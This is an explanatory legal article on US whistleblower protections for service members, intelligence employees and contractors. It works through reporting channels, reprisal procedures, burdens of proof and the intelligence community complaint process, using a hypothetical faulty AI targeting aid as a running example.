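# Legal protections and constraints for military and intelligence whistleblowers in the United States

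## Who counts as a whistleblower in secret government work, and which law covers them?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in the organization where they work. In 1778 the Second Continental Congress resolved that everyone in the country's service had a duty to inform Congress or another proper authority of misconduct by officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), that resolution and the laws of the following century or so gave whistleblowers little they could enforce. Congress later granted real protection against punishment to one group of workers at a time: most civilian federal employees in 1978 and 1989, members of the armed forces in 1988, intelligence employees in stages between 2010 and 2014, and the employees of intelligence contractors in 2018. Because there is still no single whistleblower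 law, a person in secret work has to find out which statute applies before reporting anything. A report that one statute protects can end the career of someone that statute doesn't cover.

### One fault and four people who notice it

In a hypothetical case, the armed forces use classified targeting software that marks objects in sensor images as likely military targets and gives each one a confidence score. After technicians replace the sensor, the software makes more mistakes, but its scores stay as high as before, so operators get no warning. The software then fails a test that should have stopped its use, and a program official waives the result.

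Four people notice the fault. A service member who operates the aid sees high scores on objects that are plainly not targets. A civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency finds the same errors when checking the output against other intelligence. A contractor's engineer, who holds a security clearance, ran the failed test. The fourth person works for the company that developed the AI model inside the aid and has no clearance, but has read an unclassified error report that points to the same fault.

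### The vocabulary of secrecy and of complaint

Classified information is information the government has restricted because its release could damage national security. The levels, from lowest to highest, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. To see any of it, the person must also have a "need to know", meaning their official work requires that particular information.

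As a result, the four people cannot freely share information with one another. If the engineer sent the classified test report to the developer's employee, it would be an unauthorized disclosure, even though both work on the same product. Similarly, the analyst's clearance gives no general right to read the service member's mission records.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) sets a procedure for taking serious complaints to the congressional intelligence committees. In the Act's findings, Congress claimed its own need to know of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch, including the intelligence agencies. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a legislative history for the Congressional Research Service, quotes these findings.

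Most complaints in secret work go first to an inspector general, the official inside an agency who receives complaints and investigates both wrongdoing and reprisal. A disclosure is protected if a whistleblower law covers both its subject and its recipient; the military statute uses the term "protected communication". Reprisal means taking or threatening an unfavorable action, or withholding a favorable one, because of a protected disclosure. A bad evaluation, a missed promotion, or a transfer to meaningless work can be reprisal. An agency has not committed reprisal if it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

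### Who speaks, what about, and to whom

Protection depends on who makes the report, what it is about, and who receives it. The statute does not cover a report that fails any one of these tests, even if the report is true and important.

The statute that covers a whistleblower depends on who employs them, not on their security clearance. An engineer at a company and an analyst at a federal agency may hold identical clearances and read the same documents, but Congress wrote different laws for them.

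The statutes protect reports on many of the same subjects. The service member's law is the U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions*, known as the Military Whistleblower Protection Act (MWPA). It covers reports that someone broke a law or regulation, abused their authority, grossly mismanaged their work or grossly wasted public money. It also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and of certain threats of violence or property damage. The speaker does not have to be right, but must have a reasonable belief. Under the civilian act, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer with the same essential facts could reach the same conclusion. *Truth-Telling in the Military* (2026), a guide by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group that represents whistleblowers, explains that Defense Department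 investigators apply the same test to service members.

Small differences in wording between the lists affect which complaints are protected. The notes to the military section of the U.S. Code record that in 1998 Congress changed "mismanagement" to "gross mismanagement", which made that ground harder for service members to use. The reprisal law for intelligence employees uses only "mismanagement", and DeVine recounts that Congress struck "gross" from related provisions in 2022. So the analyst could complain that officials handled the failed test badly, while the service member would need to show something worse or rely on the danger.

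A waiver raises a further difficulty, since some official probably had the power to grant it and none of these laws protects a mere disagreement about policy. A report that the waiver was unwise is therefore weak, while one saying that it keeps in use a system likely to misidentify people is much stronger, because it describes a danger. In civilian cases, the Congressional Research Service explains, the deciding board weighs how likely the harm is, when it may occur and how serious it would be. The board has also counted dangers to a specific group inside the government as dangers to "public" safety.

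The easiest mistake for a well-meaning person to make is choosing the wrong recipient. A service member may take a protected communication to any member of Congress, but among congressional recipients, the analyst's reprisal law covers only the intelligence committees and their members. If both wrote identical letters to a senator who sits on neither committee, the service member's letter could qualify for protection, while the analyst's would fall outside that law.

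### A lawful classified disclosure and a leak

A lawful classified disclosure passes secret information through a secure channel to a legally permitted recipient who is entitled to hold it. A leak passes it to someone with no such authority, even if the content is identical. The engineer makes a lawful disclosure by handing the test report to a cleared inspector general, but leaks it by handing it to a reporter. DeVine states that the intelligence whistleblower laws do not cover classified disclosures to the media or to a foreign government. A leaker also risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no public-interest defense, so a defendant cannot avoid conviction by showing that the leak revealed wrongdoing.

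The line is easiest to see in the civilian law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, whose core section stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. The rules change with the audience:

- An employee may tell anyone, the press included, if no statute specifically prohibits the disclosure and no executive order requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs.
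- An employee may take even classified information to an inspector general or to the Special Counsel, who heads an independent agency that investigates reprisal.
- An employee may take classified information to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

Courts have read the limits on the first of these narrowly. The Congressional Research Service cites a case in which a U.S. Park Police chief's statements to the *Washington Post* were protected disclosures, and *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation is not a "law" that can remove protection. Neither decision helps someone who discloses classified information, because the act has a separate exclusion for information kept secret under an executive order.

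The U.S. Code forbids anyone to restrict service members from communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general, unless the communication is "unlawful." In 1988, Congress removed a second exception, for communications that violated a regulation necessary to national security. DeVine points out that Congress never added a procedure for keeping classified information safe in these communications. It is unclear whether the ICWPA fills this gap. DeVine finds no provision in it for members of the armed forces, while the Government Accountability Project presents it to service members as a lawful path.

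### Why the 1989 act leaves these people out

The 1989 act is the main protection for most of the federal workforce, and it is stronger than what Congress gave people in secret work. The Office of Special Counsel investigates complaints. If it closes the case, or if 120 days pass, the employee can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employment disputes, and then to a federal court. None of the four people in the example can use this route. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Who Can File a Prohibited Personnel Practices Complaint?* lists the workers for whom the office cannot obtain corrective action, including members of the uniformed military, federal contractors, and employees of private employers and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The office also does not take reports of the wrongdoing itself from contractors or members of the armed forces,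 according to its *Who Can File a Disclosure of Wrongdoing Complaint*.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 does not cover service members. The act amended the civil service laws, and the U.S. Code's *Civil service; armed forces; uniformed services* defines the civil service to exclude positions in the uniformed services. The military has a different system of ranks, orders and discipline, and Congress passed a separate whistleblower statute for it.

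Congress excluded intelligence employees from the Whistleblower Protection Act by naming their agencies in the U.S. Code: the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The usual explanation is the protection of classified information, which fits the way the act works. The act lets employees speak to any audience about unclassified matters, and a dispute can go from an outside investigator to a board and then to a court. Each step would expose secrets to more people. This explains why Congress wanted a different channel for intelligence employees, but it does less to explain why that channel had to be weaker, since an inspector general or a cleared judge can also handle secrets.

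The President may exclude other units whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but only before the agency takes the disputed personnel action, such as a firing. In *Czarkowski v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2004), a case about a Navy special projects office, a federal appeals court held that only the President or a lawful delegate can make this exclusion, and that the board cannot infer it from evidence that an office does intelligence work. Many civilians in the Defense Department therefore keep the full protection of the 1989 act. A civilian test official in an ordinary Army program office who objected to the waiver would probably be one of them.

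### The laws side by side

The main rules below are given as of January 2025 for the civilian act, September 2025 for the military statute, March 2024 for the intelligence laws and December 2024 for the contractor statutes. The ICIG is the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, and the DNI is the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. PPD-19 is a 2012 presidential directive against reprisal.

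| Person | Main law | Permitted recipients | Who investigates reprisal | Can a court hear the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service member | MWPA, 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Any member of Congress; inspectors general; Defense Department auditors and investigators; chain of command; courts-martial; others designated by regulation | DoD inspector general, or a military service's inspector general subject to DoD approval | No direct suit; a court can review the decision of a military records board |
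| Civilian intelligence analyst | 50 U.S.C. 3234 (job) and 3341(j) (clearance); PPD-19 | Supervisors up to the agency head; agency inspector general; ICIG; DNI; intelligence committees and their members | Agency inspector general, then possibly a panel under the ICIG | No |
| Cleared engineer on an ordinary defense contract | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Members of Congress and committee staff; inspectors general; contract overseers; law enforcement; courts; company officials who handle misconduct | DoD inspector general | Yes, after the administrative steps |
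| Cleared engineer on an intelligence contract | 50 U.S.C. 3234(c) and 3341(j) | Much as for the analyst, including officials of the contracting agency | Agency inspector general, then possibly a panel under the ICIG | No |
| Uncleared employee of the AI developer | 10 U.S.C. 4701 if the developer is a defense contractor or subcontractor; otherwise none of these laws | As for the engineer on a defense contract | DoD inspector general | Yes, if 10 U.S.C. 4701 applies |
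| For comparison: civilian defense employee outside intelligence | Whistleblower Protection Act, 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Anyone, for most unclassified matters; inspector general or Special Counsel for classified ones; Congress within limits | Office of Special Counsel | Yes, after the Merit Systems Protection Board |

On an ordinary defense contract, the engineer can go to federal court more directly than the service member who has to rely on the targeting aid. The engineer loses that access if the customer is an intelligence agency, even if the test and the fault are the same. The intelligence reprisal law, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, and the 1989 act both exclude the FBI, whose employees are covered by a separate statute.

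### Nondisclosure agreements

Everyone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal classified information to unauthorized people. The agreement does not require total silence, though many signers think it does. In 2012 Congress amended the civilian Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 so that officials may not enforce a nondisclosure agreement on covered employees unless it contains a set statement. Under the statement's wording in the U.S. Code, the agreement's terms "do not supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" existing rights and duties concerning classified information, communications to Congress, reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, and any other whistleblower protection. The 2012 law also put a similar statement into Standard Form 312, the government's usual agreement for classified information, so people whom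 the 1989 act does not cover also see it.

Officials may not impose agreements that forbid covered employees to report wrongdoing to Congress, the Special Counsel or an inspector general. The Government Accountability Project similarly tells service members that gag orders and agreements are unenforceable to the extent that they conflict with whistleblower statutes.

The statement preserves only the rights the signer already had. For the analyst, that means the right to report to the recipients on the analyst's own list. It does not protect a signer who discusses classified facts with a journalist. The developer's employee may never have signed a government form. That person's confidentiality agreement is probably with the company, and the 2012 rule on federal personnel does not govern it.

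A 2013 law in the notes to the military section of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of any agreement that could restrict service members or civilian employees from communicating with Congress. The requirement does not cover agreements that restrict only contractors' employees. The notice is due within 30 days and must include the legal basis, the reason for the restriction, the kinds of people who must sign, and the text of the agreement.

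An unresolved dispute between Congress and the executive branch underlies these rules. The executive branch has long maintained that agency heads may control what rank-and-file employees disclose to Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have at times been reluctant to resolve the conflict. Congress has responded with statutes and with a yearly ban on paying the salary of any official who blocks a federal employee from talking to it.

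## How does the Military Whistleblower Protection Act work?

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act (MWPA) began as one sentence that forbade anyone to restrict a service member from communicating with a member of Congress, but did not forbid punishing the service member afterwards. In 1988 Congress banned such punishment, extended the law to communications with inspectors general and set up a complaint procedure. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress named the chain of command as a recipient in its own right in 2004, and in 2013 it expressly protected service members whom a commander merely suspected of reporting. The last amendment listed in a June 2026 copy dates from December 2022 and only updated a cross-reference.

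### The bans on restriction and reprisal

Restriction, the attempt to block a service member's contact with Congress or an inspector general, can occur even if no one punishes the service member. Under the Department of Defense's *Uniform Standards for Evaluating and Investigating Military Reprisal or Restriction Complaints* (2021), also known as DoD Instruction 7050.09, investigators ask whether someone said or did something that would have deterred a reasonable service member in the same position.

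In the targeting example, suppose the commander tells the operators that nobody may write to Congress about the confidence scores until the program office approves the letter. That order could count as restriction even if a service member writes anyway and faces no consequences. The subject of the letter does not matter, as long as the communication is lawful.

The ban applies to every "person", so the offender does not have to be the member's commander or even belong to the same service. In June 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General listed a completed investigation into an allegation that an Air Force colonel had restricted an Army major from communicating with an inspector general and Congress.

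The Act bans reprisal for any lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general. It also bans reprisal for a report to any other listed recipient, such as a superior in the chain of command or a military investigator, but only if the report concerns one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

Protection for communications to Congress is an exception to the general rule that whistleblower laws do not protect disagreements about policy. If the service member tells a battalion commander only that the waiver was unwise, the statute probably doesn't protect the member, but the reprisal ban applies if the same opinion is in an unclassified letter to a senator. However, the U.S. Code ties the inspector general's duty to look into reprisal to reports on the listed subjects, so a member who writes to Congress has good reason to describe the danger as well as the bad judgment.

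In 2013, Congress also ruled out several reasons for denying protection. A communication keeps its protection whatever the member's motive, and even if someone had already disclosed the same information. It also keeps its protection if the member made it orally, while off duty, or to a person who took part in the wrongdoing. Reports made in the normal course of duty count as well, so if an operator's job includes recording the software's errors, the commander cannot argue that an error report is unprotected because it was routine work.

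The Act protects service members while they are still preparing a communication, and also when they testify or help in a related investigation.

### What counts as punishment

The statute gives examples of prohibited reprisals but does not limit the prohibition to them. One example is a significant change in duties that does not fit the member's grade, such as assigning an officer who would normally run a crew to count spare parts.

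In 2016 Congress added two kinds of conduct, unlike ordinary personnel decisions, to the reprisals the Act prohibits. One is a superior's failure to respond when subordinates retaliate against or harass a member because of a report. The superior must have actually known about the retaliation or harassment, so carelessly failing to notice it is not a violation.

The other addition is the retaliatory investigation, meaning one requested, directed, started or conducted "for the primary purpose of punishing, harassing, or ostracizing" a service member for a protected communication. The word "primary" makes this hard to prove, because a commander who also had a genuine reason to investigate can argue that it was the main one.

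A commander can easily find a legitimate reason to investigate a whistleblower who does classified work. For example, a service member preparing a complaint might copy classified mission records onto the wrong computer, which is a real security violation. The statute's term for this is "collateral misconduct", and it lets the commander first consult a superior, an inspector general or a senior military lawyer about how to handle it. Doing so gives the commander an affirmative defense, which is a separate ground for defeating a charge of retaliatory investigation. Whistleblowers can avoid this kind of misconduct by asking an inspector general how to deliver classified evidence.

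### From the complaint to the report

A service member who suffers reprisal can complain to the Department of Defense (DoD) inspector general or to an inspector general in one of the services. A service inspector general who receives a complaint must promptly notify the DoD inspector general. The investigator must come from outside the immediate chain of command of both the member and the accused, or from an organization at least one level above the member's own.

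The member has one year to file after learning of the personnel action. Until 2013 the limit was 60 days. Under the instruction, the year runs from the most recent alleged action. The inspector general may accept a late complaint for compelling reasons, for example because someone actively misled the member about their rights or because the member filed in time with the wrong office. Complaints of restriction have no one-year limit.

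The inspector general then evaluates the complaint. Under the 2021 instruction, an inspector general below the DoD level has 60 days to recommend closing the case or investigating it, though a September 2025 memorandum on inspectors general also bears on how they handle complaints. The evaluator looks for four elements:

1. **Protected communication:** the member made or prepared one, or someone believed that the member had.
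2. **Personnel action:** someone took or threatened an unfavorable action, or withheld or threatened to withhold a favorable one.
3. **Knowledge:** the person responsible knew or suspected that the member had made or was preparing the communication.
4. **Causation:** the communication led to the action.

The threshold at this stage is low. The complaint only has to support an inference that the person responsible knew of the communication and that it could have been a factor in the decision. But all four elements must be present. If the commander who transferred the operator didn't know about the communication, the case normally ends there, even if the transfer was unfair.

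A service inspector general who wants to close a case for lack of evidence must send the recommendation to the DoD inspector general for review and approval. The service can close a case without prior approval if the complaint is late or a duplicate, or if the member has voluntarily withdrawn it or stopped responding. Before closing a case because the member has stopped responding, the investigator must make at least three attempts at contact, send a written warning and wait at least 10 days. A service member who deploys after filing can lower the risk of such a closure by leaving several ways to be reached.

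If the case goes forward, the instruction calls for a written plan and for sworn, recorded interviews with the complainant, the accused and knowledgeable witnesses. Anyone interviewed may bring a private lawyer. A legal office must review the final report.

If an investigator concludes early that reprisal more likely than not occurred and that the member will suffer immediate hardship, the inspector general must notify the civilian secretary who heads the member's department (Army, Navy or Air Force). The secretary may act before the investigation ends, and the statute lets the secretary decide what action to take.

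Every 180 days after the investigation begins, the inspector general must tell the member, the service secretary and the Secretary of Defense how far it has progressed and how much longer it should take. The rule sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, though people often mistake it for one. Before 2016, the 180 days ran from receipt of the allegation, and the inspector general had to send a single notice, only if the report would take longer than that.

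The member receives a copy of the report within 30 days after its completion, or after its approval if a service's inspector general investigated. The copy may leave out interview summaries and documents, but the member can request them.

An inspector general who receives an allegation of reprisal must also investigate the original complaint, in this case about the targeting software, if nobody has done so or if the earlier investigation was biased or inadequate. Until 1994, the inspector general could decline to do so when the alleged wrongdoing took place during combat. Congress removed that exception, which would have mattered a great deal to anyone reporting errors by a weapon or targeting system in use.

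### What the service secretary must do

An inspector general can find that reprisal occurred but cannot reinstate the whistleblower. The inspector general's report goes to the service secretary, who has 30 days to decide whether to take corrective or disciplinary action.

If the inspector general finds reprisal, the secretary must order whatever action is necessary to correct the member's record. Until Congress amended the law in December 2016, the secretary had this duty only after independently finding a sufficient basis for concluding that reprisal had occurred. The secretary can no longer avoid the duty by disagreeing with the inspector general.

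The same amendment, however, loosened the rule on discipline, which had required the secretary, after finding reprisal, to take any appropriate disciplinary action against the offender. Congress replaced that requirement with a duty to report to the inspector general on the action taken, and the secretary now decides whether to impose discipline. A secretary who decides against any action has another 30 days to give the reasons to the member and the Secretary of Defense.

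### The records board and the Secretary of Defense

Each military department has a board for the correction of military records, a panel of civilians that can change a service record to fix an error or injustice. For example, it can remove a bad evaluation, which may reopen a promotion. The member can apply to the board even if the inspector general did not substantiate the complaint. The board must review any inspector general's report, and it may also ask for more evidence, hear oral argument and allow cross-examination.

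The board must consider a member's request for a hearing but may refuse it. If it holds one, the department may provide the member with a military lawyer, but only if the inspector general found probable cause to believe that reprisal occurred, the service's top lawyer thinks the member would benefit, and the member has no outside counsel. A member whose complaint the inspector general rejected therefore probably has to pay for a lawyer or go without.

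A member who is dissatisfied with the service secretary's decision may appeal to the Secretary of Defense, who has 90 days to uphold or reverse it. Members of the Coast Guard can make this appeal only when the Coast Guard is operating as part of the Navy.

The statute is not entirely clear about when a member can appeal. It allows an appeal after "all administrative review under subsection (f)". Until 2013, subsection (f) described the records board. Congress then inserted a new subsection (f) about the service secretary's 30-day decision and moved the board to subsection (g), but the amendment notes record no matching change to the appeal provision. Read literally, the current text lets a member appeal without waiting for the board, though Congress may have overlooked the reference.

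The following table gives the main time limits and the consequence of missing each one.

| Step | Time limit | Consequence stated if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Member files a reprisal complaint | One year after learning of the personnel action | Inspector general may decline to act |
| Service inspector general evaluates it | 60 days after receipt | None |
| Inspector general sends progress notices | Every 180 days after the investigation starts | None |
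| Inspector general sends the report | 30 days after completion or approval | None |
| Service secretary decides on action | 30 days after receiving the report | None |
| Service secretary issues a final decision on an application to the records board | 180 days after the application | Law treats the member as having exhausted the board's process |
| Secretary of Defense decides an appeal | 90 days after receipt | None |

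A service member can lose the case by missing a deadline, but officials generally can't lose it by missing theirs. If they don't decide an application to correct military records on time, however, the member can go to court.

### What courts will hear

A service member cannot sue a commander or the government directly under the MWPA. In *Acquisto v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the act creates no private right to sue, because Congress provided an administrative remedy instead. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears many claims for money against the government, held in *Hernandez v. United States* (1997) that it had no jurisdiction over a claim under the act. The act does not provide for damages.

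Older case law also limits lawsuits by service members. In *Chappell v. Wallace* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let enlisted sailors seek damages from their superior officers for alleged constitutional violations. The Court reasoned that such suits would disrupt military discipline and that Congress had created a separate justice system for the armed forces.

But *Chappell* also noted that courts can review a records board's decision and set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or not supported by substantial evidence. The judge does not hold a new trial on whether the commander retaliated. If the board ignored the inspector general's report or gave no sensible reason for rejecting it, the member has a reasonable argument. If the board weighed conflicting evidence and explained its decision, the member will probably lose, even if the judge would have decided differently.

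Courts normally expect people to use up administrative remedies before suing. Once the board's 180-day limit passes without a final decision, the government can no longer argue that the member should have waited for the board.

### The burden of proof

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. The MWPA does not specify one for the final finding of reprisal. It uses "more likely than not" for the early finding that triggers a hardship notice. Inspectors general apply the same standard, called a preponderance of the evidence, to their final conclusions.

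To decide whether the communication caused the action, an investigator weighs together four kinds of evidence listed in the instruction: the timing of events, the stated reason for the action, the motive of the accused, and the treatment of similar people who had not blown the whistle. If the accused would probably have taken the same action anyway, the investigator does not substantiate the complaint.

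Under the 1989 civilian act, the employee must first show that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the personnel action, meaning that it played some part. Proof that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The agency must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

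The military evaluation stage resembles the first civilian step, since the evaluator asks whether the communication "could have been a factor", but service members do not have the civilian burden of proof. Passing the military evaluation leads only to an investigation, whereas passing the first civilian step places a heavy burden of proof on the agency.

### One set of facts under both rules

Suppose a sergeant reports errors in targeting software to an inspector general on March 1. Her commander learns of the report on March 10. On April 20, he removes her from the operating crew, a post that had improved her chances of promotion. He says she twice missed a required certification, and records confirm this. Two other operators also missed certifications; one lost his post, and the other received only a warning. A witness remembers the commander complaining that the sergeant had embarrassed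 the unit.

The sergeant can easily establish a protected communication, a personnel action and the commander's knowledge of the communication, but causation is harder. The six-week gap and the commander's remark support her claim, the missed certifications support his defense, and the treatment of the other operators gives some support to each. An investigator might reasonably conclude that the commander would probably have removed her anyway, in which case the complaint fails.

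If the same things happened to a civilian test official in an ordinary Army program office, he could show that his report was a contributing factor in his removal, because his supervisor knew of it and acted within six weeks. The Army would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him even without the report. It would probably lose, because one of the two comparable employees kept his post and a witness heard the supervisor complain about the report.

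The law does not define these standards as percentages, but rough numbers can illustrate the difference. If a fair reader of the file sees a 55 or even 60 percent chance that the removal would have happened anyway, the sergeant loses and the civilian wins. Both would lose if the supervisor had signed the removal order in February, before any report, and both would win if he had written that he was removing them for going to the inspector general.

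One argument for the military rule is that commanders move people often and at short notice. If they had to justify every such decision by clear and convincing evidence, they might hesitate to remove an incompetent operator who had once complained. But the commander controls the records, chooses when to act and knows the real reason for the decision. The civilian rule puts the burden of proof on the side that has this information, while the MWPA leaves the sergeant relying on an investigator to find it.

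### The Army War College case

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2025), announced on December 10, shows how the elements apply when the evidence is stronger. It concerned an Army Reserve colonel who was supporting a seminar for senior leaders at the U.S. Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and had made protected communications to members of Congress. An active colonel and a Defense Department civilian then allegedly removed the complainant from those duties in reprisal.

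The office substantiated the allegation. It found that the civilian employee had expressed "retaliatory animus" about the complainant's communications to members of Congress and to others at the seminar. The employee had then unduly influenced the Army colonel to release the complainant.

The finding matters when one person signs an order and another has the motive. The Army colonel made the decision, but the hostility came from the civilian employee, whose lack of military rank was no defense because the reprisal ban applies to any "person". Evidence of open hostility also made causation much easier to prove than it would be for the sergeant in the example above.

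The office recommended that the Secretary of the Army consider appropriate action to remedy the removal and remedial action regarding the civilian employee. It announced no recommendation for action against the colonel who gave in. As in every case under the act, the investigators could only make recommendations, and the service secretary made the decision.

### When retaliation is a crime

The MWPA treats reprisal as an administrative matter. Since January 1, 2019, retaliation has also been a separate crime under Article 132 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces. The U.S. Code's *Art. 132. Retaliation*, in a copy updated in September 2026, makes it an offense to wrongfully take or threaten an adverse personnel action, or to withhold or threaten to withhold a favorable one. The offender must intend either to retaliate against someone for reporting a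 crime or making a protected communication, or to discourage someone from doing so.

The maximum punishment includes a dishonorable discharge and three years' confinement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* (2020).

Article 132 is broader than the MWPA in that the victim can be "any person", so an officer who punishes a civilian employee for reporting a crime could be guilty of it. It is narrower in that only people subject to the military code can commit the offense, which normally leaves out civilian employees such as the one at the War College. It also requires a personnel action or the threat of one, so a commander who only orders the crew not to contact Congress may have committed restriction under the MWPA without committing retaliation under Article 132.

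The lists of protected communications differ slightly too. Article 132 leaves out communications to recipients whom the department has designated only by regulation. Its U.S. Code definition also has no separate category for reports of threats to kill or injure people or damage property, but the article protects people who report crimes, and such threats will often be crimes.

A prosecutor must prove the offense, including intent, beyond a reasonable doubt. The sergeant's evidence would fall well short of that standard. Even a substantiated complaint may not support a conviction, because substantiation requires only a preponderance of the evidence. The victim also cannot insist on a trial, since military authorities decide whether to prosecute. Article 132 may deter commanders, but it does not by itself restore a lost post or correct an evaluation.

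### Reporting an unlawful order and refusing one

Suppose the commander orders the sergeant to keep using the targeting software, and the sergeant reasonably believes that doing so would violate the law of war. If she reports the order to an inspector general, the MWPA protects her even if the order turns out to be lawful.

The MWPA protects communications but not the act of refusing an order. It has no clause like the one in the 1989 civilian law, which expressly protects an employee who refuses an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation.

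The sergeant's statements while refusing the order may still be protected. If she tells her commander that the order is illegal and explains why, she is making a report to someone in her chain of command, and he may not punish her for it. But he can argue that he is punishing her for disobedience and would have punished anyone else who disobeyed. Under the military burden of proof, that argument will often succeed.

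A service member's main defense against a charge of disobedience comes from criminal law, because Articles 90 and 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punish disobedience only of lawful orders. But the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets the rules for military trials, allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys such an order at their own risk. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

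*United States v. New* (2001) shows the risk of refusing an order one believes is unlawful. Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he sincerely believed the order was unlawful. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. The highest military appeals court upheld the conviction and held that the judge, not the panel that serves as a military jury, decides whether an order is lawful.

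An order to shoot prisoners would be patently illegal, but an order to keep using software that an official has approved under a waiver probably would not be, even if the software is dangerous. The sergeant might show that a particular strike would be unlawful if she could see that the target is a civilian home, but a general objection to the software's error rate would give her a much weaker defense.

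Obeying an order can also be risky, because service members cannot rely on superior orders as a defense if they knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. They may therefore have to judge an order within seconds, even though a court can later take months to decide whether they were right.

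## How can an intelligence employee take a complaint to Congress?

A service member may write to any senator about the targeting software without asking permission. The civilian analyst who finds the same errors at the Defense Intelligence Agency has to go through more steps. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA), the complaint goes first to an inspector general, then to the head of an agency or the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), and only then to the House and Senate intelligence committees. DeVine points out that the act did not protect anyone who used this process from punishment.

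The U.S. Code sets out the procedure three times in nearly the same words, for the CIA's inspector general, the inspectors general of other agencies, and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), whose office Congress created in 2010. PolicyRisk's *§416 Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of the second version, directs employees and contractors of the Defense Department's four intelligence agencies to the DoD inspector general, and FBI employees and contractors to the Justice Department's inspector general. Anyone who works for an intelligence agency or its contractors may instead go to the ICIG. The employee's choice of inspector general affects which official will later control the complaint.

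### The clocks

The employee must make the complaint in writing. Since December 2024, the inspector general has had to help the employee write it or, if that is not feasible, write down a spoken complaint.

The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible", which does not require a full investigation. Since December 2024, the 14 days have begun when the employee confirms to the inspector general that he or she intends to report to Congress, rather than when the complaint arrives. Submitting a complaint without mentioning Congress does not start the 14-day period, so it is wise to put the confirmation in writing the same day.

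The inspector general sends the complaint and the credibility finding to the agency head, or to the DNI if the employee went to the ICIG. That official has seven calendar days to forward the complaint to the intelligence committees and may add comments. If the analyst confirms the intention to report to Congress on March 2, the ICIG must decide by March 15. If the complaint reaches the DNI that day, it must reach the committees by March 22. Starting with the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general can add a week, because that inspector general has seven days to pass the complaint to the DoD inspector general.

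The rule is less clear for complaints that the inspector general does not find credible. DeVine writes that only credible complaints go forward. But the statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (updated April 2026), requires the ICIG to decide "whether" a complaint appears credible and, after making "such a determination", to send it to the DNI. Read literally, that includes a determination that the complaint is not credible.

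Under the statute, the employee may also contact the committees directly if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately. The employee must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees, and must then obtain and follow the agency head's directions on how to do so securely.

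| Step | Who must act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a complaint to the DoD inspector general | Inspector general of a defense intelligence agency | 7 days |
| Judge whether it appears credible | Inspector general who handles it | 14 days from the employee's confirmation |
| Forward it to the intelligence committees | Agency head or DNI | 7 days |
| Tell the employee about each action | Inspector general | 3 days |
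| Give the employee security directions for direct contact | Agency head or DNI | No limit |

The lack of a deadline in the last row turned out to matter a great deal. Courts cannot make up for it, because the statute bars them from reviewing what inspectors general and agency heads do under the procedure.

The text also does not cover an agency head who receives a credible complaint and refuses to forward it, because the direct route opens only when the inspector general rejects the complaint or fails to relay it accurately. An employee with a credible complaint could therefore have no express right to take it to Congress, while one whose complaint was rejected could at least ask how to do so.

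An employee who has submitted a complaint may, without anyone's approval, tell a member or staffer of either intelligence committee that the complaint exists and when it was submitted. The employee may not reveal its contents this way, but a committee that knows the date can track how much time has passed and ask about the complaint.

Two other changes from December 2024 widened access. Former employees may use the procedure for matters that arose while they were employed. A person without the right clearance may also give classified information to an inspector general, as long as they follow security procedures. The law treats such a disclosure as authorized, so it does not violate a nondisclosure agreement or the secrecy laws. This could help the AI developer's uncleared employee if someone sent them the classified test report by mistake, but it would not excuse taking the report home or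 keeping a copy.

### What counts as an urgent concern

The procedure covers only an "urgent concern". Despite the name, the danger need not be imminent. The main one of three categories is "a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". The second category is making a false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity, or willfully withholding such a fact from Congress. The third is reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

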